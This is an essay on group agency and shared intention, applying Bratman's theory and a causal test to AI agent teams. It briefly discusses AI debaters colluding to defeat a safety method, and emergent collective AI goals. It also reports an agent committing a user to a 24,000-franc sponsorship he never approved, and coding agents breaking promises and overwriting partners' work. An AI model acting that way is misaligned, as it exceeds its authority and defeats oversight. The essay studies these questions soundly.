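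Brown (2025), in *Bratman on institutional agency*, argues that Bratman's theory can't explain institutional belief because it can't explain what evidence an institution has. Bratman distinguishes what an institution believes from what it merely accepts for practical purposes by how closely its position follows the evidence. If an institution's evidence is whatever its procedures admit, an oil company can get rid of inconvenient evidence by excluding climate science. Brown finds it implausible that an institution's evidence is whatever any member knows, because a university department would then have evidence of sexual harassment even when only the harasser and the victim know about it and nobody has used the department's well-designed complaints system.

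A similar problem arises with reasons. Suppose an oil company reduces its activity in a river delta and gives protecting birds as the purpose in its official decision. It may have included that purpose only to attract environmentally minded investors, and it may even check that the birds benefit because the investors check too. Conversely, a company with a record of giving up profits for the environment may adopt a green policy for environmental reasons without stating them. We need to know a company's reasons to decide whether it deserves praise, but stating a reason is neither necessary nor sufficient for acting on it.

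Brown recommends exploring a more robust realism, which attributes plans directly to institutions instead of building them, as Bratman does, out of individual and shared plans. A realist would still have to explain what makes one reason the company's real one. Bratman could try to answer this by considering what the company's procedures would lead it to do if its purposes conflicted. If it would return to the delta as soon as investors lost interest in birds, it was probably acting for profit. This test might help identify an institution's reasons, but it doesn't settle what evidence the institution has.

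### Agents and subjects

On Bratman's account, institutions are agents with intentions, but they are not rational subjects in the way people are. Pettit goes further, claiming that suitably organised groups are subjects and even persons of an institutional kind. He argues that they function as a subject does, and that we have no reason to treat this as mere appearance.

Some philosophers think that a mind must have a point of view, as well as behavior that we can explain by ascribing attitudes to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hans Bernhard Schmid proposes that a group can have a mind only if each member has a plural self-awareness, comparable in some ways to a person's awareness of themselves. Schmid thinks that some groups have minds in this sense.

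If Schmid is right, a good decision procedure is not enough to make a group a subject. The graduate student who worked on rockets without caring about the space race may have had no sense of the project as "ours". If the student counts as a member of the United States, and every member must have this sense, then the United States was not a subject, however consistently it pursued its aim of beating the Soviet Union.

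## A causal test for treating a group as one agent

Researchers who worry that simple AI systems might together form an agent with its own aims are less concerned with whether the group is aware of itself. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call this emergent agency and distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent goals. A group has an emergent capability if it can do something that no member can do alone. For example, a program that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that synthesises chemicals might together be able to design dangerous compounds. A group has an emergent goal if ascribing that goal helps us predict what the group does, but not what any one member does.

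Their standard example is the termite mound. Termite colonies contain millions of insects and build mounds several metres tall, according to *Validating a Termite-Inspired Construction Coordination Mechanism Using an Autonomous Robot*. Whether a termite picks up or drops a pellet depends on what it finds at that spot, such as the shape of a growing pillar or a chemical signal. Biologists still disagree about the exact cues, as *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites* notes. According to *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects* (2017), it is unlikely that any insect has a blueprint of the finished nest. Treating the colony as wanting to build a mound therefore helps predict what the colony will do, but attributing that goal to a single termite does little to predict its next move.

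Hammond and colleagues imagine AI moderation programs on a social network that each only increase engagement or filter out unwanted content, but together steadily push users' political views in one direction. In early 2025, the researchers knew of no collective agent made up of advanced AI systems, although simple robots modelled on termites had built large structures without central control. Interest in such groups has grown since. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large collectives of AI agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence.

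Hammond and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in ascribing goals to a system only when this is useful for prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues turn this criterion into a formal test for groups.

### When one variable counts as an agent

The test uses causal models, which consist of variables and arrows showing which variables directly affect others. In a causal game, some variables are decisions and others are payoffs. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule for how it depends on the variables that point to it. The mechanism of a decision is the policy of the agent making it.

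Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips the wrong way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7,

and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.3. So it goes right. If someone now puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will go left. By contrast, a rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

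Jørgensen and colleagues build on this idea. In their framework, a variable is an agent relative to a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, and a standard of rationality. The variable must follow a policy that the standard allows, whatever the other mechanisms in the model are. Their main standard is best response, which allows only policies with the highest expected utility given those other mechanisms.

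Every variable passes this test if the utility function gives all outcomes the same value. The rock in the pipe then maximises its utility whatever it does, so describing it as a utility maximiser yields no real predictions. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if some change in the other mechanisms would make it respond differently to the same information.

This condition excludes the rock but not the constant utility function. A system that switched policies for no purpose whenever its surroundings changed would still meet the definition, since every policy is a best response when all outcomes are equally good. So besides finding that a group is a non-trivial agent, we need to know which utility function it is maximising and whether that function rules out anything the group might have done.

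### Two models of the same group

To apply the test to a group, we need a detailed causal model with a decision for each member and a simple one with a single decision for the whole group. We also need to specify how the variables, their values and interventions in the detailed model map to those in the simple one. An intervention is a change that someone makes to a mechanism from outside, such as moving the cheese.

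The simple model is a valid abstraction if it makes no difference when we translate. We can make a change y in the detailed model, see what happens and translate the result, or we can translate y first and see what happens in the simple model. For every intervention that we know how to translate, the two must agree:

translation of (result of y) = result of (translation of y).

This includes the case where we change nothing, so the simple model must also match the group's ordinary behaviour. If it does all this, and the group's decision in the simple model is a non-trivial agent, the group counts as a collective agent.

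A group does not automatically pass the test because its members share a goal. Jørgensen and colleagues consider two players with the same payoffs as the footballers in the Hi-Lo game. If each makes the best response to the other, they may both choose right, whereas a single agent choosing for both would always choose left, so the simple model that treats them as one agent is wrong. The earlier procedure of Kenton and colleagues gets this type of case wrong because it assigns all the decisions of a human and a robot to one agent when they share a utility function.

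If each footballer instead chooses as if moving first, expecting the other to respond as well as possible, both go left. The single-agent model then gives the right answer as long as one combination is clearly best, so the footballers now count as a collective agent, even though they and their aims are the same as before.

The two players are still separate agents by List's test, because each player's own reasoning explains that player's actions. The causal test requires only that a single-agent model correctly predict the pair's behavior, so passing it doesn't show whether the group is anything beyond its members.

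### An actor and a critic

The framework's main example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to obtain a reward. In an actor-critic system, one part (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's score is the critic's prediction for the action it takes. The critic's score falls as its prediction gets further from the actual reward. Neither part pursues the reward itself, because the actor aims for high predictions and the critic aims for accurate ones.

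Suppose such a system controls a delivery robot that can take the left or the right corridor. The left one is clear 80 per cent of the time and the right one 30 per cent. The robot earns its reward with probability 0.9 if the corridor is clear and 0.1 if it is blocked. An accurate critic predicts

left: (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.74
right: (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.1) = 0.34,

and the actor goes left. If the corridors swap their traffic, the critic's predictions swap too, and the actor goes right. But if we swap the traffic and keep the critic's old predictions in place, the actor still goes left. It responds to the corridors only through the critic.

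The simple model leaves out the critic and has one agent that chooses the corridor with the higher expected reward. It also predicts left before the swap and right after it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree no matter how likely each action is to lead to each state or each state is to bring the reward. The system as a whole therefore acts as an agent that maximises reward.

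This solves a puzzle about what such systems have an incentive to influence. A standard method for identifying incentives from single-agent diagrams suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has any incentive to affect the state of the world, although the system as a whole obviously tries to. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that a coarser diagram with one agent would give the right answer, but had not justified using it.

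The proof assumes a critic that always makes the best possible predictions, but real critics make mistakes. It also covers only some interventions. Nothing in the simple model corresponds to the critic, so we can't use that model to predict what would happen if someone tampered with the critic's predictions. The actor would follow the false predictions even if they led to less reward, which a reward maximiser with accurate information would not do. The pair passes the test because tampering with the critic is not one of the changes that the modellers translate.

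### Parts that never adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that can rule out collective agents. Roughly, if the parts of a group never change their policies, the group is at most a trivial agent. The parts may still react to what they observe, as long as they react in the same way whatever the other mechanisms are.

The result also assumes that every intervention possible in the simple model corresponds to at least one in the detailed model, and that the simple model keeps all the information on which the group's decision depends. If both assumptions hold, then in any situation the simple model allows, the parts respond to the same information in the same way, and so does the group.

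The second assumption matters because a crude summary can make fixed rules look like adaptation. Suppose drivers always stay home in snow and drive in rain. A model that records only "wet weather" will show them driving less in wet weather as snow becomes more common, though no driver has changed their policy.

If termites follow fixed building rules, this result counts against treating the colony as an agent, even though ascribing a goal to it is useful. Kenton and colleagues similarly argue that a thermostat is not an agent by their definition, because it would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have made a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. A model of the termites could likewise include natural selection, which would presumably have produced different rules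 if mounds had been useless. Pettit's bottle robot also fails this test if its program is fixed, though it meets his definition of an agent.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could help with debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. Debate may fail if the debaters collude, so developers would like to confirm that they don't form a collective agent. But debaters that learn from each other during training don't have fixed policies. After training, a debater may still change its approach in response to what it reads. Whether that counts as a new policy or the old policy applied to new information depends on which variables the modeller includes.

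### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Most groups will fit a single-agent model only approximately. To measure how closely, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is their own country's pollution and Q is the world total. The first term is the benefit of polluting activity, the second makes that benefit level off, and the third is the harm from pollution everywhere. The numbers a, b and d vary between citizens. The interventions reduce a, as a tax or a campaign might, by different amounts for different people.

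The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ². A neural network learned from 1,000 random sets of interventions how to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in countries' preferences. The test used 500 further sets. A baseline always predicted the pollution levels that would occur without any intervention. The errors below are average absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

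| Voting rule | Error of the collective model | Error of the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, and payments give them a reason to report honestly. The country then chooses the pollution level that maximizes its citizens' total utility. The sum of utility functions of the form above has the same form, in which A is the sum of the citizens' a's, and so on. Each country is therefore exactly the agent that the simple model describes, and the remaining error comes from imperfect learning. Since this answer was known in advance, the case serves only as a check that the method works.

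Under median voting, a country adopts the middle value of its citizens' preferred levels. The simple model should fit the result well, although this is not guaranteed. When preferences change, a different citizen may be in the middle, but even the smallest country has 99 citizens, so the new median citizen will usually want nearly the same level as the old one, and the country's behaviour will change smoothly.

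Under the third rule, a dictator drawn at random from each country's citizens decides for the country. After any one draw, the country consistently pursues the dictator's aims, but the next draw may bring a dictator with different aims, and the network has no information about who was drawn. The baseline's error is almost four times as large as under the other rules, so the draw seems to matter more than the interventions. The collective model did even worse than the baseline, probably because the network learned accidental patterns from the draws in its training data. It failed even though Jørgensen and colleagues tried to improve its chances by giving it an estimate of D/B for each country, based on the citizens' average.

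Under a permanent dictator, by contrast, the country would have exactly the dictator's utility function and would easily pass the test. However, Pettit doubts that a group run this way is a good example of group agency.

The success with median voting is also weaker evidence than it looks. If each country makes its best response to the others, its pollution is

q = A/2B − (D/B)Q.

We can rearrange this to get A/B = 2(q + (D/B)Q). So for any pollution levels and any values of D/B, there are values of A/B that make those levels an equilibrium. The network can set these values freely, and can use the preferences of all 1,000 citizens to set them for any one country. It could therefore have fitted almost any regular pattern of pollution, whether or not the countries behaved like agents. The baseline doesn't help rule this out, since it assumes that interventions have no effect.

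A harder test would let each country's preferences depend only on its own citizens, then check whether the country reacts as the model predicts when only other countries change. The procedure does use such cases to estimate D/B, but the overall error doesn't show how well the model fits them.

### What the modeller has to choose

The same difficulty arises for causal abstraction in general. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under reasonable assumptions any neural network matches any algorithm if we allow arbitrarily complicated translations between them. In one experiment, they compared language models with random, untrained settings to an algorithm for identifying the indirect object in a sentence. They found translations under which interventions on the two matched perfectly, although the untrained models can't do the task. Restricting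 the translations, for example to linear ones, removes the problem, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a translation may be. Jørgensen and colleagues leave such restrictions to be decided case by case. Anyone who claims to have found a collective agent should therefore also show that the translation is simple, or that it works for interventions unlike those used to find it.

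The test's result also depends on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues note that if a model of the mouse left out the cheese, their method would identify the mouse's position as what it wants. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every judgment about agency depends on such choices, including where to draw the system's boundary and what counts as adapting. Even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has a goal if we are willing to say that its goal is to set the temperature to 20 degrees. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of a perspective, not of the system.

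Once we have fixed the variables, the interventions and the translation, whether the single-agent model predicts the group correctly is a matter of fact, so that objection goes too far here. Two researchers who make different choices can both be right, because they are testing different claims. The claim "this group is an agent" is therefore incomplete unless we say which interventions it covers.

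The test can be applied to groups whose members have no minds, and it allows for degrees. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) similarly measures how well we can predict a single system by assuming that it pursues a given utility function. It allows for every level of competence, so a clumsy agent can still score well. Degrees also suit groups better than a yes or no answer, since hardly any company or committee is perfectly rational. But allowing for degrees leaves open how good the predictions have to be for a group to count as an agent. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this to an older question in the philosophy of science, about when an approximation explains something better than a more accurate account does.

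Because the test ignores what goes on inside a group, it may count markets as agents. Suppose three buyers will pay up to 10, 7 and 4 for an item, and three sellers have costs of 3, 5 and 8. A competitive market would produce two sales. A single agent who wanted the largest total gain would also arrange two, because a third item would cost 8 and be worth only 4 to its buyer. If the cheapest seller's cost rose from 3 to 9, there would be one sale in either case. The market behaves like an agent that maximises total gain, although no buyer or seller has that aim and nothing in the market represents it. The market is not an agent under List and Pettit's definition, which requires representations. It may still be right to count it as one for safety purposes, because a system that keeps returning to the same outcome is hard to redirect whether or not it represents anything.

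Corver (2025), in *Explaining collective agency*, objects to treating groups as black boxes at all, and holds that the main evidence for what a group believes or wants should be the intentional states of the members involved in its internal processes. This might matter for Moen's political party, whose members vote tactically against climate science. Someone who looked only at the party's statements and votes might conclude that it had misread the evidence.

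However, a well-chosen intervention can expose the mistake. If the members came to favour cuts for some unrelated reason, the party would start to accept the science, even though the climate evidence had not changed. A model of the party as an agent that follows the evidence would fail to predict this. But an outsider would be unlikely to think of that intervention without some idea of the members' motives, so Corver is right that we need to look inside the group, at least to decide what to test.

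Interventions are easier with software than with political parties, because developers can copy a group of AI agents, change one agent's instructions and run the group again. A remaining obstacle is that the framework's models describe agents whose policies have settled into an equilibrium. Jørgensen and colleagues note that agents learning at the same time may instead go through cycles, each adapting to the others' latest policies, which these models do not capture.

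## Whether AI agents can share intentions

A model that treats several programs as one agent can predict what they do without showing whether they share an intention. Computer scientists took up the question of shared intention around 1990, while trying to design programs that could work as a team. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) contrast ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate by following signs and rules, with a convoy, where drivers are doing something together. They add that a convoy seems to act more like a single agent with beliefs and goals of its own. But their definitions refer only to what the members believe and want, so the definitions describe a kind of shared intention and not a group agent.

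### What breaks when teammates don't tell each other

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, imagine a driver who leads another towards home until the second driver recognises the way. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this, but the arrangement still breaks down easily. A leader who realises that they don't know where the follower lives has to give up leading, and can then speed off. A follower who recognises the road can pull over to enjoy the scenery. Even if neither happens, each driver may think it has. If the follower stops with engine trouble, for example, the leader may conclude that the follower now knows the way, and drive on.

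To fix this, Levesque and colleagues start with a single agent. An agent has a persistent goal if it believes that the goal is not yet achieved, wants to achieve it, and keeps wanting to until it believes that the goal is achieved or impossible. Replacing "believes" with "mutually believes" is not enough to extend this definition to a team, because it fails as soon as one member learns something alone. A leader who discovers that the goal is impossible has to drop it at once, although the team was supposed to keep it until both drivers knew.

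They therefore define a joint persistent goal. Two agents have one if they mutually believe that the goal is not yet achieved and that both want to achieve it. In addition, until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or pointless, they must mutually believe that each of them is in one of two states:

- the agent still wants to achieve the goal, or
- the agent has privately concluded that the goal is achieved or impossible, and wants this to become mutual belief.

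An agent who learns that the goal is impossible gives it up, but becomes committed to telling its partner. Each agent can keep working when its partner goes quiet, because the partner is committed to speaking up if it learns that the goal is impossible.

The definition assumes that the agents can always reach mutual belief eventually, but the two generals could not because their messenger was unreliable. In *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) show that joint behaviour is possible without common belief in the standard sense. They propose a variant of common belief that depends on what each agent believes when it performs its own part, which suits programs that act at different times.

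The commitment to tell goes beyond Bratman's account. If Ann discovers that there is no flight to Boston, she can no longer intend the trip, so the planning norms that gave her a reason to help Bill with his luggage give her no reason to call him. Bratman can say that she ought to call because she has led Bill to rely on her, but that is a moral reason. A designer who can't count on a program to respond to moral reasons has to build in the commitment to tell.

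Grosz and Kraus's *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (1996) presents a rival theory, SharedPlans, that doesn't rely on a special joint attitude. In their main example, Kate makes a starter, Dan makes lasagna, and they make dessert together. They need to agree on how to make the dessert, but neither needs to know the details of the other's dish, as long as they don't both need the same pan at once. Each must also intend that the other succeed, a commitment missing from an earlier version of the theory. Grosz and Kraus say their theory has the features that Bratman's 1992 account of cooperation requires. Like Bratman, they allow the plan to be partial, so Kate can decide on mushroom puffs before she has a recipe.

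In *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, Tambe describes teamwork failures among programs acting as helicopter pilots in a military training simulator. The programs had no such theory, only coordination rules that their designers had written for the situations they expected. In exercises in 1995 and 1996, one company commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. Another pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling the others, who then planned an unnecessary detour around it.

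Tambe's program STEAM added about 300 general rules for teamwork, based mainly on joint persistent goals and partly on SharedPlans. Under these rules, a commander who ends an engagement must make sure the whole company knows. In test runs, the pilots avoided almost all the earlier failures, and Tambe reused all the rules unchanged for a team of transport helicopters.

A duty to tell was not enough by itself, because a crashed agent can't report anything. In another failure, a scout crashed into a hillside and the company waited indefinitely for its report. STEAM therefore also records which roles each step requires, so the others can infer that the step has failed. Teams that always communicated sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as teams that weighed the burden of sending a message against the risk of staying silent. With more than six or seven pilots, the simulation of the constantly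 communicating teams could no longer run in real time. But in one of the missions, a team that sent almost no messages got stuck on the way to the battle.

### Three agents repair a program

Today's language-model agents can take on work that nobody has written specific rules for. Suppose three of them are fixing a clinic's booking program, which shows the wrong appointment times to patients who book video calls from abroad. One agent works on the code that saves the times, another on the code that displays them, and the third on tests.

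The storage agent makes the program convert each appointment time to the patient's time zone before saving it, and the display agent makes it do the same conversion before showing the saved time. With either change alone, a patient five hours ahead of the clinic correctly sees a 9:00 appointment as 14:00. With both, the program converts the time twice and the patient sees 19:00.

Real coding agents run into the same problem. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) studies changes by independent agents that merge without textual conflicts but then fail hidden tests, because the agents had outdated information about each other's changes. Giving each agent its own files does not prevent conflicts either. In a sample of 715 pairs of changes, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that 47.3 per cent of the textual conflicts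 were between agents that had not edited any of the same files. This can happen when agents start from different versions of a program, because one agent's edits may conflict with changes that were already in the other's version.

The three agents could work in any of four arrangements:

- As **separate workers**, each has its own task and may not know that the others exist. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) treats this as a common situation in large projects, where several programmers each delegate work to their own agent.
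- Under an **orchestrating program**, each carries out the task it receives, and the orchestrator combines the results.
- As **peers with a shared plan**, all three know the aim of the whole repair, exchange messages and keep a common record of who will do what.
- As a **team with a decision procedure**, they also have a standing rule for settling questions such as which part of the program should convert the times, and they act on the answers later.

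### What would show each building block

For now, suppose that an agent intends something if it has a state that guides its behaviour the way an intention guides a person's. We can then look for Bratman's five building blocks in what the agents do and the records they leave.

The first condition is that each agent intends the whole repair. If its own tests pass but the patient still sees 19:00, such an agent will keep working or at least report a problem, whereas an agent that intends only its own part will stop. Separate workers could meet this condition if someone told each of them to get the booking program working. But if none knew about the others' intentions, they would be like the neighbours who each sing along from their own window.

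To check whether the intentions interlock, a developer could give the storage agent permission to change the display code. The quickest way to finish might then be to delete the display agent's work and replace it, which would be like driving Bill to Boston in the trunk of a car. If the storage agent intends the repair to come about partly through the display agent's intention, it will propose a change instead.

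The third block, meshing sub-plans and mutual responsiveness, should leave clear evidence in the record. For example, the record might show that the storage agent announced its plan to convert the times, the display agent pointed out the clash, and one of them changed its plan. Helping is further evidence. If the testing agent stalls because it has no bookings from abroad to test with, a partner that intends the whole repair has a reason to supply some.

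Software can also detect clashes between plans before anyone acts on them. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff, 2026) describes a prototype that stores the intentions of several factory programs. In its example, a production scheduler registers a plan to run a batch from 14:00 to 16:00 that needs about 92 per cent of peak power, while an energy manager registers a plan to keep the load below 80 per cent from 13:00 to 17:00. The system detects the conflict and suggests delaying the batch. This warning shows only that the plans clash, and whether the agents intend their plans to mesh depends on how they respond to it.

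To test persistence interdependence, suppose the display agent's user gives it a different job, and it announces that it has dropped the repair. If the storage agent's intention depends on its partner's, the storage agent should then stop, or look for a new partner before continuing. It should not stop just because a reply is late. If both agents stop because an orchestrator has shut them down, that is not evidence of interdependence either, since neither stopped because of the other.

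Openness requires that each agent can find out what the others intend. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) describes a tool that lets coding agents coordinate without a central server, by reading and writing task records that travel with the code. These records can show which agent has claimed a task and when two agents conflict over one. The display agent needs to know about the storage agent's plan before both have written their code, so a list of finished changes would not be enough.

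The four arrangements differ in which blocks they provide:

| | Separate workers | Orchestrating program | Peers with a shared plan | Team with a decision procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each intends the whole repair | Only if instructed to | The orchestrator may; the workers need not | Yes, if the plan guides them | Not required |
| Intentions interlock | No | Not among the workers | Possible | Not required |
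| Sub-plans mesh | Only by luck | The orchestrator sees to it | The peers see to it | The procedure can see to it |
| Each intention depends on the others to persist | No | No | Possible | Not required |
| Intentions are open | No | To the orchestrator | Yes, if the record is current | Decisions are open; intentions may not be |

Only the peers have everything they need to share an intention, and even they might not share one. Workers under an orchestrator can still act together in Salomone-Sehr's sense, by following a common plan that none of them needs to know. If the orchestrator told the workers about one another and relayed their plans, it would be more like Claire, the forewoman who coordinates two painters. The workers might then share an intention too, as long as each intended the whole repair.

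### Whether the agents only seem to share an activity

A sceptic can accept all this evidence and still deny that the agents intend anything. Yao (2026) takes this view in *Acting with AI*, a proposal about who should pay when an AI agent causes harm. Yao uses Bratman's 1992 conditions to find the point at which a person and an AI system stopped following the same plan. In one case, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A court could establish from the interaction log that he had authorised the aim but had never seen this step, without having to decide what the agent intended.

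For this purpose, Yao's conditions are "diagnostic rather than constitutive". Yao holds that current AI systems do not form we-intentions, have no normative commitments and cannot take part in genuine common knowledge. On this view, they imitate responsiveness and persistence well enough to create a "functional illusion" of shared activity, which leads people to trust them too much. Yao is writing about people working with AI systems, but if the claim is right, three AI agents can't share an intention with one another either.

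Bratman, however, defines an intention by what it does. In a passage that Kaufmann quotes, he says that to intend something is to be in a plan state, which he explains by its role in planning. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) turns this into a list of roles. For example, an agent that intends something keeps track of whether its attempts succeed, and it need not intend every side effect it expects. Suppose the storage agent expects its repair to slow the program down. If the patient still sees the wrong time after the repair, the agent will try again, but if the program runs as fast as before, the agent will not try to slow it down. This suggests that it intends the repair but not the slowdown.

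If some state of the agent plays all these roles, then on Bratman's theory it is an intention. One can still deny this by adding a requirement that does not follow from Bratman's conditions. Searle and Ludwig require a connection to consciousness. Manuel Velasquez, as Fourie describes him, similarly holds that conscious individuals have intentions literally, whereas groups have them only in an "as-if" sense. Yao cites only a 2004 paper, published long before language-model agents, for the sentence denying that AI systems have we-intentions, commitments and common knowledge.

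Two of Yao's three points are weak objections to Bratman's account. The account requires only ordinary intentions about what "we" do, not a special kind of we-intention, and Bratman now asks only that each party's intention be accessible to the others. The point about normative commitments is stronger. On Bratman's theory, a person with inconsistent plans is irrational, and it is not obvious that we can criticise a program in the same way. Yao wants developers to build planning norms into their systems, for example by requiring a user's approval before any major payment. But a check that blocks the payment from outside makes the agent comply with the norm without giving it any regard for the norm. To count as a planner, an agent would have to notice the conflict and revise its plan itself.

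### Whether language-model agents have stable plans

In one older kind of program, intentions are easy to locate because the program keeps separate records of what it believes, what it wants and what it has decided to pursue. The last of these determines its next actions. In *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, Agiollo and Omicini (2025) review this design, which goes back to work by Bratman and his colleagues, and warn that developers who build agents around language models increasingly leave such records out.

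Many language-model agents write down a plan, but this does not show that the plan guides them. Someone could test this by editing the storage agent's notes to assign the time conversion to the display code. The notes guide the agent's behaviour if it then stops converting times, but not if it carries on as before.

The evidence on how well such agents plan is mixed. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks, such as stacking blocks or assigning patients to hospital beds, and checked every action against a formal description of the task. When models wrote out a whole plan in advance, the best setup solved 78 per cent of the solvable tasks. When agents acted step by step, the best setup solved at most 40 per cent. This is surprising because the agents could have written the same plan first and then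 carried it out. The agents checked the current state of the task before only 7.3 per cent of their actions.

Ten of the tasks were impossible. The models recognised this in 32 of 360 attempts, and wrongly declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440. An agent like this rarely gives up a goal, but it lacks the stability Bratman describes, which allows people to reconsider when they learn something new. It would also make a poor teammate under Levesque and colleagues' rules, because it can't tell others that a goal is impossible if it hasn't noticed.

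These results are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026, because the experiment deliberately used models not trained for long reasoning (two versions each of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0). In an earlier test that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite, o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognised 27 per cent of impossible block-stacking tasks, which is better but still low. More recent systems complete much longer projects. Genewein and colleagues mention one that translated a program of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. It probably could not have done this unless something kept track of what was finished and what remained.

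That something could have been a task list, together with software that kept feeding the list back to the language model, rather than the model itself. But Bratman's definition concerns the role a state plays, not where it is stored. If the list guides what the whole system does, and the system revises the list when it finds a conflict, the model and the list together may be the planner.

Keeping a plan is also harder with a partner. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) found that pairs of coding agents broke explicit promises and overwrote changes that they expected to merge cleanly. The models tested included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are also no longer the newest. A broken promise doesn't prove that the agent never intended to keep it, since people break promises too. But when an agent's promises don't predict its actions, its partners have little to base their own plans on.

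### Copies of one model

The three repair agents might all be copies of the same language model, with the same weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds). They would then probably give similar answers to the same question, so they might seem to need little coordination.

However, agents can make similar choices without having interlocking plans. Suppose the storage and display agents each decide, without communicating, that only the display code should convert times. Their plans mesh, but only because the same training led both to the same answer. A developer could test for this by telling only the storage agent that another program needs the saved times in the patient's time zone. If the agents are responsive to each other, the storage agent will tell the display agent, which will stop converting. If they merely think alike, the storage agent will start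 converting, the display agent will continue, and the patient will see 19:00 again.

Thinking alike helps agents coordinate when they all have to make the same choice, as in the Hi-Lo game, but it can hinder them when they have to do different things, as in the repair. If three copies each pick one of three tasks by the same fixed rule, such as taking the first on the list, they will all pick the same one. If each picks at random, the chance that they cover all three tasks is (3 × 2 × 1)/27, or about 22 per cent. They would do better to record who has claimed which task.

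Perhaps, though, the copies are one agent working in three places rather than three agents who need to share an intention. Levesque and colleagues prove that if the two parties to a joint persistent goal are the same agent, the joint goal is just an ordinary persistent goal. The joint version adds something only because separate agents can come to believe different things. A single agent that finds out its goal is impossible knows to drop it, but when one member of a team finds this out, the others may not know.

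By this standard, the three copies are several agents as soon as they work from different information. If the storage agent finds that the old bookings are unreadable, the testing agent doesn't have this information until it gets a message or reads the record. The helicopter pilots each ran on their own copy of the same software, Soar, and the commander still left the others behind. Many of the pairs that Khatua and colleagues tested were also copies of one model, and they misjudged each other's plans.

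Copies of one model can also have opposing aims. A developer can run one copy to defend a program and another to break into it. If the weights were the agent, that agent would be trying to do both. It is more natural to treat each running copy, with its own instructions and information, as an agent, and the weights as something these agents share. The number of agents can change, however. When someone duplicates a running agent with its memory and instructions, the two copies start with the same beliefs and aims, and they differ only once they receive different information. Conversely, copies that read from and write to one memory at every step would have little left to tell one another, so it would be reasonable to count them as one agent.

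### AI organisations as group agents

Genewein and colleagues suggest that a fully automated corporation could be a group agent, with representations and aims distinct from those of the AI agents in it. They base this on List and Pettit's theory and present it as a possibility rather than an observation. They also note that the members could be copies of a single base agent, and might communicate fast enough for a central decision-maker to hear from every member directly, without the layers of management that human companies need.

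A company in which one orchestrating agent makes all the decisions may be a worse example of a group agent than one with many independent departments, because we can describe it as that agent with many helpers, as Pettit says of a group with a dictator. The repair team with a decision procedure is a better candidate. Suppose the team decides, and records, that the program will always save appointments in the clinic's time zone. The agents that made the decision may stop running an hour later. If the agents that replace them read the record, follow it and revise it when it conflicts with new evidence, the decision explains what the team does in a way that no single agent's plans can.

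Each of these agents could vote when asked and do the tasks it receives without intending the whole repair or having any plans about the others. The team would then be a group agent even though its members share no intention. The peers might share an intention but not form a group agent. A team could also be a group agent with a shared intention, if its members intended the repair together and used the procedure to settle their disagreements.

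A team's judgments may differ less from its members' judgments if the members are copies of one another. A team that votes separately on each condition for releasing a program can release one that none of its members would have released, just as the three colleagues could end up on a train that each of them opposed taking. This can't happen if the agents are copies that have seen the same evidence and answer alike. The team then judges as each member does, and we can explain what it does by what any one of them thinks.

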